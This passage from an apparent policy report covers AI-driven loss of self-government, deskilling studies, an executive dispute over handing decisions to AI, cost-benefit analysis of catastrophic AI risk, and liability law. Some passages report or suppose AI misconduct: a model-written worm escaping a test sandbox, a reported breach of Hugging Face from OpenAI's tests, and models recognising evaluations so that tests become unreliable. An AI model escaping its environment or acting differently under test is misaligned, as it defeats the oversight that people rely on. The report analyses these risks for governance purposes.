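Sentencing is harder, because a better sentence could mean one that prevents more crime, treats similar offenders more equally or shows more mercy. A trial of the system can measure reoffending, but choosing reoffending as the yardstick is a moral decision. If citizens make that choice and can revise it, they are still governing. A prisoner who perhaps voted against the system may still object, wanting an explanation from someone accountable for the sentence. The republic adopted the system freely, but a state always imposes its decisions on some people who did not agree to them. The budget consists almost entirely of moral choices, such as how to divide money between hospitals and schools.

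The citizens agreed to every step and benefited from each, but they never voted on whether to stop governing themselves. Similarly, someone who borrows a little money every month agrees to each loan without agreeing to go bankrupt. The citizens' consent to each step therefore does not show that no wrong occurred.

The most plausible wrong is that, between votes, the republic loses the ability to reverse its decision without anyone choosing this. Some years after it hands sentencing to an AI system, the last experienced judge retires and the law schools stop teaching sentencing. The republic can then no longer return sentencing to judges, or even check whether the system still decides better than they would, and citizens born later never had a say. The republic could have used the same system and kept the choice open by continuing to train judges and having them decide a sample of cases every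 year.

Someone who values self-government only for its results may ask what the later citizens have lost if the system really does remain better. In practice, those citizens can't know whether it does. They may also reasonably prefer to make their own mistakes, but this moral argument will persuade only people who already value self-rule for its own sake.

### Evidence on dependence and lost skills

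Several studies have measured whether people lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI for other patients and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

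*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where neither group had a chatbot. A second chatbot, which gave hints and withheld answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

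Adults can learn less when they use AI, too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

These results concern skills rather than values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to values. It used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 2,100 had a severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, for example because the user let Claude decide who was in the wrong in a relationship. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have almost 48,000 of them. Users also tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, so a company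 that trains its models on user approval could make the problem worse.

The study measured the potential for distortion but did not track whether users' values changed. There is decent evidence that careless use of AI can erode particular skills or prevent people from learning them, and that better design can limit the damage. Nobody has shown that a whole population is losing the ability to think for itself. The trials are also short, whereas the republic lost its judges over a generation.

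### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions over to AI. On November 25, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

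Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, though he also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made them less well than AI would. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the statistics show that the cars are safer.

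Rival executives had already begun to criticise the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Ball had adapted his Harvard lecture into *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on how people can keep control of their institutions.

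Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the Axios report confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by the report.

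The executives disagree less than the headlines suggest. All three reject rule by AI, and their companies all sell systems that automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction is sound for cars and cancer drugs, but much of governing consists of tasks that a system could complete from beginning to end, such as choosing who receives a donated kidney or deciding which families a social worker should visit. A government that delegated enough of these tasks would have delegated much of its power, even if it never held a vote on whether AI should govern.

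On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on these limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Such limits could slow a sudden loss of control, but they would do less about gradual delegation, since the system that took over sentencing in the imaginary republic only had to be better than the judges.

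### Values differ and always change

People disagree about religion, sex, property and punishment, and most societies have changed their views on all four, so there may seem to be no "human values" for AI to threaten. Printing, schooling and television also changed values, often for somebody's profit.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants AI systems to follow human values, because somebody has to choose whose. It weakens the other three claims much less, since they concern people's ability to form, defend and revise whatever values they hold. The case against lock-in even depends on change being valuable. In England and Wales, sex between men was a crime until 1967. A government in 1950 with AI that detected every offence and answered every argument for reform might have made that law permanent, with the approval of many voters.

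It is harder to tell a healthy change of values from an unhealthy one. One test is whether people would still endorse their new views if they understood how those views had changed, and whether they can encounter opposing views and act on them without punishment. The second condition is needed because a generation whose chatbots had praised obedience since childhood might sincerely endorse obedience. Television in a country with many channels and a free press roughly passes this test, while a single state chatbot fails it. No test will settle every case, since parents and teachers also shape children's values without their consent.

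### What law can and cannot protect

Law deals with disagreement over values by using public procedures to give some values a definite form. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, turns concern for dignity, privacy and equal treatment into rights that a court can apply. EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Democratic accountability takes the form of regular elections, in which voters can remove the people who govern them.

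*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using law to guide AI systems themselves. Developers now mostly train models to follow company policies or satisfy individual users, and the public has little say in either. Democratic legislatures and courts have a better claim to speak for people who disagree. A system that followed the law would, for example, refuse to make fraudulent claims when selling a product, whether or not the law on fraud formally applied to it. Kolt and colleagues call following the law a "lower bound", because a system can obey every law and still do harm. Obeying the law would also be a poor protection in a country whose laws are unjust.

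Law can use limited lock-in to prevent a worse form of it. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity or the principle of democracy, but leaves voters free to change most other things.

Legal rights don't cover everything people value. A nursing home that confines its residents to bed may violate their rights, but a woman who lets a chatbot settle her family quarrels has consented, and no court would find that anyone had wronged her. People also consent to one transaction at a time, so their consent doesn't cover the combined effect of many small choices. A republic could run out of trained judges even though every vote was lawful and no law required anyone to keep training them.

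Rights also need people to enforce them. The Charter includes a right to education, so a court could order the government in the earlier example to reopen its schools. But officials would have to carry out the order, and the government had already replaced them with machines it controlled.

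## How law can weigh an unlikely disaster

A law against an unlikely disaster burdens people now to prevent harm that may never come. Lawyers and economists have several rules for deciding when that burden is justified. Most start from the expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. The rules give different answers when nobody knows the probability, as with most of the AI disasters that worry legislators.

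### The negligence formula

American courts have a well-known formula for deciding how much care is reasonable. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a federal case decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss if an accident happened (L). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if

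B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is useful to compare a precaution's burden with how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a model's escape would do $1 billion of damage, and a developer could cut the chance of an escape from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 by spending $2 million to isolate its models during tests. The expected loss would fall by $9 million, so the developer should spend the money. If the chance fell only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the expected loss would fall by $9,000, and a reasonable developer could decline to spend the money.

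Judges and juries rarely put numbers into the formula. They usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, and the formula is an account of what makes that conduct reasonable. They also judge the conduct after an accident, when everyone knows the danger was real, so the accident can seem more predictable than it was. A company can estimate P for common accidents from its own records, but it has no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened.

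### Cost-benefit analysis in US regulation

Federal agencies make a similar calculation before anyone is harmed. In 1981, President Reagan ordered them to regulate only where the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires that benefits justify costs and is still formally in force, according to Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. The order binds agencies rather than legislatures, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had to pass such a test, but major Commerce Department rules under a statute like the FRONTIER bill normally would.

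To compare lives with dollars, agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in their own risk of death. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,420 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they accept $14.2 million for one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently sets the value at $14.2 million.

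A hypothetical safety rule for frontier models costs $100 million a year and slightly reduces the chance of an event that would kill one million people.

| Cut in the yearly chance of the event | Expected lives saved each year | Value of the benefit | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1.42 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $14.2 million | No |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $1.42 million | No |

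The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a million deaths by about 1 in 142,000. Nobody can measure whether a safety rule for AI achieves more or less than that. An analyst would need to know how likely the event is and how much of that likelihood the rule removes, and there are no past cases to calculate either from. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about the benefit by a factor of a thousand, while lowering the value of a life from $14.2 million to $10 million would change it by less than a third.

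The 2003 version of *Circular A-4*, the White House's manual for regulatory analysis, lets an agency describe several scenarios without estimating how likely each one is when uncertainty is very great. The Biden administration replaced that version in 2023, after publishing a draft that brought catastrophic risks into the analysis, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the White House budget office restored the 2003 version in February 2025.

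Fraas and his co-authors think the current administration is abandoning cost-benefit analysis in practice. An order from January 2025 requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to save more in compliance costs than the new rule adds. The harm a rule prevents doesn't count toward this test, so unless the White House granted an exemption, an AI safety rule could fail however many lives it was likely to save. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain, according to ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026). Scientists have studied deaths from air pollution for decades, so if those estimates are too uncertain to count, no estimate of AI catastrophe could qualify, and every rule against it would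 appear to have costs and no benefits.

### The precautionary principle in EU law

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off guarding against serious harm. The EU's treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and the EU's courts have extended it to public health. In the *Pfizer* case of 2002, they upheld a ban on feeding an antibiotic to farm animals, although scientists had not proved that the practice made human infections harder to treat. But they also held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough and that officials must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as they can. Under the European Commission's guidance from 2000, precautionary measures should also be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision as evidence improves.

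In EU law, the precautionary principle permits officials to act before they have proof, but it doesn't specify how much they should do. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI recognises the principle's importance for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that precautionary frameworks suit general-purpose models badly, and that regulators should address specific applications case by case (AEI, 2024).

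The best-known objection to precaution comes from the American law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that it creates risks of its own. A rule that keeps an unproven AI system out of hospitals prevents its mistakes, but some patients may die of cancers that the system would have found. If officials must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, they can neither allow the system nor forbid it. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, agrees and points to pandemic lockdowns that reduced access to health care. He adds that heavy restrictions on AI could slow the development of tools that make it safer.

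Sunstein proposed limiting the precautionary principle to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This excludes most everyday uses of AI, because their failures are limited in size and happen often enough for their probability to be estimated.

### Choosing without probabilities

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A government wondering whether a future model will help someone start a pandemic faces uncertainty.

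Regulators can sometimes justify a rule without knowing how likely each outcome is. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulation is worthwhile whatever the odds. This comparison fails when the benefit could be anything from nothing to the survival of humanity, as it could for many AI rules.

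Another method is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with a choice devised by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take the second option. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when three conditions held together:

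- nobody can assign reliable probabilities;
- the person choosing cares little about what the riskier option might add;
- the riskier option could end in something unacceptable.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any nightmare could dictate policy.

Arbel and colleagues rely partly on maximin to argue for regulating AI as a technology, and they describe AI as "precisely the type of technology" that warrants it. The first and third conditions are plausible for engineered pandemics and loss of control. The second is much harder to satisfy, because AI might cure diseases and make people far richer, and most people care a great deal about both. Sunstein himself notes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains. Whether the second condition holds depends on the legal measure. A developer that has to publish a safety plan gives up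 almost nothing, so maximin supports that duty fairly well. Banning the training of more capable models might mean giving up a great deal, so maximin is a poor argument for a ban without some evidence about probability.

Kolt would keep cost-benefit analysis but give worst cases more weight. He calls AI's large-scale dangers "black swans", a term the writer Nassim Taleb popularised for extreme events that are hard to predict and seem obvious afterwards. Kolt's approach avoids the paralysis that Sunstein warned about, because officials still have to count a rule's costs. But he does not say how much extra weight to give worst cases, and a regulator free to choose the weight could justify almost any decision.

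*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of frontier AI, let alone assign them probabilities. This is a problem for maximin too, since a regulator has to know the worst case before trying to avoid it. The paper recommends constructing hypothetical disasters systematically, so that analysts have at least some scenarios to examine.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, thinks Kapoor and Narayanan go too far in arguing that estimates of AI extinction risk are too baseless to guide policy. He divides the risk into stages and looks for precedents for each. Machines have surpassed people at games such as chess, programs have misbehaved in ways that show failures of alignment, and humans have wiped out many less capable species. Multiplying the estimates for each stage gives a rough total.

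These precedents show that each stage is possible, but they are little evidence of how likely it is. Humans also drove other species extinct while competing with them for land and food, and it is unclear whether an AI system would compete with people in the same way. Tokson recommends maximin because the probability is unknown, but the better his method of estimating that probability works, the less reason there is to use a rule that ignores it. His more modest claim is sound, however. A government doesn't need a precise figure before it acts, and governments never had one for pandemics or climate change.

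### Fat tails

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also go wrong by leaving out the most extreme outcomes. Human height roughly follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, so extreme values are too rare to affect the average much. Wars and pandemics have fat tails, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size increases, so the most extreme ones can greatly affect the average.

Suppose an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a disaster ten times as deadly is always one-fifth as likely. The smallest disaster then accounts for 10 expected deaths a year. That figure doubles with each tenfold increase in size, reaching 640 for a disaster that kills a billion people, although the chance of that is only about 1 in 1.6 million a year. An analyst who dismissed the largest disaster as too remote would leave out about half of the total expected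 deaths.

The economist Martin Weitzman took this idea further in a 2009 paper on climate change. He argued that scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, and that once they account for this uncertainty, the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity increases. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is, and that this harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The harm from a disaster can then grow faster than its probability falls, and the expected loss becomes infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". An economist can get a finite answer by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Weitzman concluded that the usual calculations are much less reliable than they look, not that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

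William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. If harm had no limit, people would give up almost all their income to remove a tiny chance of total ruin, but they don't do this to prevent asteroid strikes. He also argued that governments can learn as the planet warms and change course before the worst happens.

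Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions. A cost-benefit analysis that values eight billion lives at $14.2 million each puts the loss from human extinction at about $114 quadrillion, which is finite. His argument about changing course is less reassuring for AI, because the climate warms over decades, whereas an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. A weaker version of Weitzman's conclusion therefore still holds. Very unlikely disasters can account for a large part of the expected loss, so an analysis that leaves them out is incomplete.

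Fat tails also raise the opposite worry, that a tiny probability of a vast loss could justify anything. Someone could claim that a new chatbot has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity, and nobody could disprove it. If the loss of everyone alive today is valued at $114 quadrillion, removing that chance would be worth only about $114,000, so counting only these people limits the spending such claims can justify. If officials also counted ten million billion people who might live in the future, removing the same chance would be worth $142 billion, and invented risks could justify spending a large part of the national budget.

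### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley criticise the case for prevention based on longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is an overriding priority. They say this argument "overshoots" because it would require enormous sacrifices from people today for minute reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They try to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more prevention.

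In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Assuming that all of it arrives at the end of the decade and discounting it by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, not counting foreign lives. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the programme would be worth its cost even without counting people not yet born.

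The assumptions are cautious except for the most important one, that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their cautious figures, the programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which doesn't leave much room for error. The figures they consider realistic leave far more. At most $10 billion of the itemised costs is for AI, and most of the rest is for biological defence. The calculation makes a good case for preparing for pandemics, which would help whether or not AI caused one, but it does little to show whether any particular AI law is worthwhile.

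Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, deals with AI alone. In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes V as 180, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and an η of just 0.01, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

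Jones's full model gives much higher figures. In the baseline, a 1% risk arrives after ten years, spending could halve it, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year until then. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in about 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, which for the United States would be roughly $300 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which society would give up at least 10% of its consumption to avoid a risk of about 1%. But that model assumes that the payment removes the danger entirely, which no known safety programme could guarantee.

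In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. By his approximation, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below about 0.33% per decade. The forecasts of extinction by 2100 collected in 2022 fall on both sides of that threshold. Spread evenly over the period, the AI specialists' 3% is about 0.4% per decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%. Jones's model therefore supports substantial spending under the specialists' forecast but none under the superforecasters'. It shows that a 1% risk would justify far more spending than most people assume, but it doesn't estimate how large the risk is.

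Jones also treats prevention as something governments buy, like research. Many AI laws instead require developers to wait, which means losing whatever benefits AI would have brought in the meantime.

### What delay could cost

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths through better medicine, though that figure is as much a guess as any probability of disaster. If a law delayed this by one year, 600,000 people would die whom AI would have saved. To save as many people, the law would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills one million people by 60 percentage points, or the chance of the extinction of eight billion people by about 1 in 13,000. A long delay is therefore very hard to justify by the smaller catastrophes, but quite easy to justify by extinction if the risk is anywhere near what many AI researchers believe.

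Wealth carries less weight than lives in this comparison, because extra money matters less to people who are already rich. In earlier work, Jones studied AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that the growth is worth the risk only if people keep valuing extra wealth unusually highly, or if AI greatly lengthens their lives. Faster development could sometimes reduce danger. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that a society advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to protect itself may do best to grow quickly through that stage. This is a serious argument against a general slowdown, though it assumes that richer societies spend more on safety.

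Arbel and colleagues give several replies to people who fear losing AI's benefits. Many of the benefits come with harms, as when growth puts people out of work. Regulation need not mean a ban, and officials could relax it in an emergency, for example if AI were needed to deflect an asteroid. Human life is already worth a great deal, and people would go on inventing things without super-capable AI. If caution turns out to be a mistake, later generations can still speed up AI development.

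The last reply is the most important, because extinction would leave no later generation to correct the mistake. But that reply holds only for humanity as a whole, since a person who dies of cancer in 2031 gains nothing from a cure that arrives in 2036. The point about bans is convincing for light rules, which would cause little or no delay, but much less convincing for the strict licensing that Arbel and colleagues favour.

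### Reversibility and the value of waiting

Waiting is worth more when a mistake would be permanent and the delay is likely to reveal something. Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring $10 billion in benefits, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so releasing the model now loses $10 billion on average. If a year of testing costs $1 billion and always finds the flaw, the developer could test first and release the model only in the 99% of cases where it is sound, for an average gain of $8.9 billion after the cost of testing.

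Two changes to the example remove most of that gain. If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, as it can when the model runs only on its own computers, it might do better to release the model early and watch it closely. And if testing found the flaw only half the time, releasing every model that passed would lose about $1 billion on average. Unreliable testing is a real problem for AI because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a mandatory delay is of little use if the tests are poor.

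The 2003 version of *Circular A-4* suggests that an agency short of data consider deferring its decision, but it also warns that delay has costs. Sunstein notes that an agency usually can't calculate those costs, because it lacks the information it is waiting for. Deferral makes sense when a legislature could learn more and still act in time, and when a mistaken rule would be hard to repeal. It makes much less sense to defer rules on releasing dangerous model weights, because no later statute could recall them.

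Governments can also produce information instead of waiting for it. Kolt suggests paying people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems. Officials could randomly assign searchers to different rewards to see which works best, then plant flaws to check whether anyone finds them. This would show how often searchers miss a flaw, though not the probability of a catastrophe. A regulator needs that miss rate, among other numbers, to decide whether a year of testing is worth the delay.

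## Liability, lawsuits and insurance

Officials who write safety rules have to judge the risk of a disaster in advance. Liability leaves much of that judgment to developers, who know their own models better than officials do and have to pay for the harm those models cause. Tort law, which compensates people for injuries, already works this way for cars and chemicals, and it applies to AI developers without a new statute. How well it deals with catastrophes depends on what victims can prove and how much the developer can pay.

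### What a victim must prove

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care (breach), that this failure caused her injury, that the harm was foreseeable and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never dealt with it.

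To prove breach, the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil expects this to be extremely difficult and points out that, under current law, not building the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. If a model had a dangerous flaw that no known test could reveal, its developer may have been as careful as anyone could be, in which case the victims would get nothing. Victims would have a better case against a developer that ran a hacking test in a badly secured sandbox, because better security is a known precaution.

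Victims must prove that the AI model more likely than not caused their harm. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help make a virus, and experts agree on a 40% chance that he would have failed without it. Every victim's claim would then fail, although the model may well have made the difference. Many victims wouldn't even know which developer to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank password a criminal steals with AI's help. She may never learn that AI was involved, or whose AI it was.

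Courts rarely hold a company liable for harm that it could not have foreseen, and they usually apply the same rule when a criminal misuses its product. Developers have weakened this defence with their own warnings. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm, written by a model, escaping from a company's test environment and damaging machines around the world. The Hugging Face breach has since shown that such an escape can happen. But judges apply foreseeability flexibly. Some have shielded gun manufacturers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Others might do the same for AI companies.

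Negligence law rarely compensates lost income unless the accident also injured the person suing or damaged their property. A cyberattack that stopped card payments for a day could therefore cost shops billions in sales that they would be unlikely to recover by suing for negligence. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied this rule against businesses that had lost customers during a long gas leak near Los Angeles.

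### Is a model a product?

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. The defect may be a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Design and warning claims often depend on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, so van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of strict liability and rules closer to negligence.

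For a strict product liability claim to succeed, a court must also accept that an AI model is a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, most of the few American decisions on software held that it was not a product unless it came inside a physical one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, says courts are still unsure. Plaintiffs therefore often plead negligence as well as strict product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both. The institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would settle the question by declaring frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers.

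The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court may presume that a product is defective if a defect seems likely but is too technically complex to prove.

Neither approach helps much with accidents inside a company. Product liability covers things a company has supplied to somebody, but the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests.

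### When a voluntary standard becomes evidence

"Reasonable care" has no fixed content, so courts look at what careful companies do. They often treat breaking a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They also give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards. Suppose most frontier developers have outsiders test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, and one developer skips the test to release its model a month sooner. If a terrorist then uses that model to make such a weapon, the victims' lawyers will cite the other developers' testing as evidence of negligence.

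A promise can carry legal weight even if breaking it brings no penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that the accord contains no mandatory timetable or sanction. A jury could still treat the accord as evidence of what a responsible developer does.

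Following industry standards helps a developer's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost two coal barges in a storm. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but few tugs carried reliable radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. This reasoning matters for AI because a few competing companies largely set their own standards. However, those companies may promise less if they expect lawyers to use their promises against them.

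### The judgment-proof problem

Even a victim who proves everything can collect only what the company has. If p is the probability of a disaster, L is the loss and W is the most the company can pay, then

expected harm = p × L

expected cost to the company = p × (the smaller of L and W)

A 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected harm of $100 billion. But a firm worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If the firm could remove the danger by spending $20 billion, society would gain $80 billion on balance, but the firm's owners would be $10 billion worse off. A firm that cared only about its owners would therefore refuse. Once the loss exceeds $1 trillion, a worse disaster costs the owners nothing more.

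The real gap is probably wider. A company's value would collapse after such a disaster, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI is likely to come from events where nobody could collect the damages.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging for an uninsurable disaster before it happens. After a smaller accident that revealed the risk of such a disaster, courts could award punitive damages in proportion to that risk. Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation, usually to punish and deter.

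Suppose an AI system causes a $50 million accident, and the evidence shows that the same conduct had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion loss instead. The court would award $50 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. The firm could pay that amount, but it could never pay for the $10 trillion loss. If its conduct leads to about ten such accidents for every 1% of catastrophic risk, it can expect to pay about $100 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm (1% of $10 trillion).

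American law doesn't currently allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. The US Constitution is also an obstacle. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the money as a charge for creating risk, which would also avoid giving $10 billion to someone who lost $50 million.

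The court would also have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance. If the true chance was 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be $100 million rather than $10 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Weil also recognises that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

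In reply to a reader's comment, he concedes that his scheme would not work very well if companies expected few warning accidents. The scheme is therefore better suited to loss of control, which produced many small incidents in 2026, than to biological weapons, which may give no such warning. It would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses unless the law required reporting.

### Strict liability

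Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Strict liability also makes a company consider whether to do the dangerous thing at all, since it must pay for the harm it causes even if it took perfect care. Judges could extend the rule to frontier AI, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges are reluctant to add activities to this category. Courts also usually decline to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to a dangerous object once the manufacturer has sold it.

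The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill published in July for state legislatures to adopt, would impose the rule by statute. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, and makes the developer pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. The harm must amount to at least one of the following:

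- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

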